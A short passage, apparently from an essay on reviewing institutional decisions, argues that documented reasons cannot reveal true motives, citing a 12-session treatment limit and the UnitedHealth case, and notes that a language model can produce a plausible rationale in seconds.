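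These methods do not work for motives. If the note gives medical advice as the reason for the 12-session limit, a reviewer can ask for the advice and compare it with the company's savings forecasts, as the patients' lawyers may do in the UnitedHealth case. But if both exist, the reviewer still cannot be sure which one led to the limit. An employee can also use a language model to write a thoughtful reason in seconds, in which case a longer explanation would not be evidence of a more careful decision.
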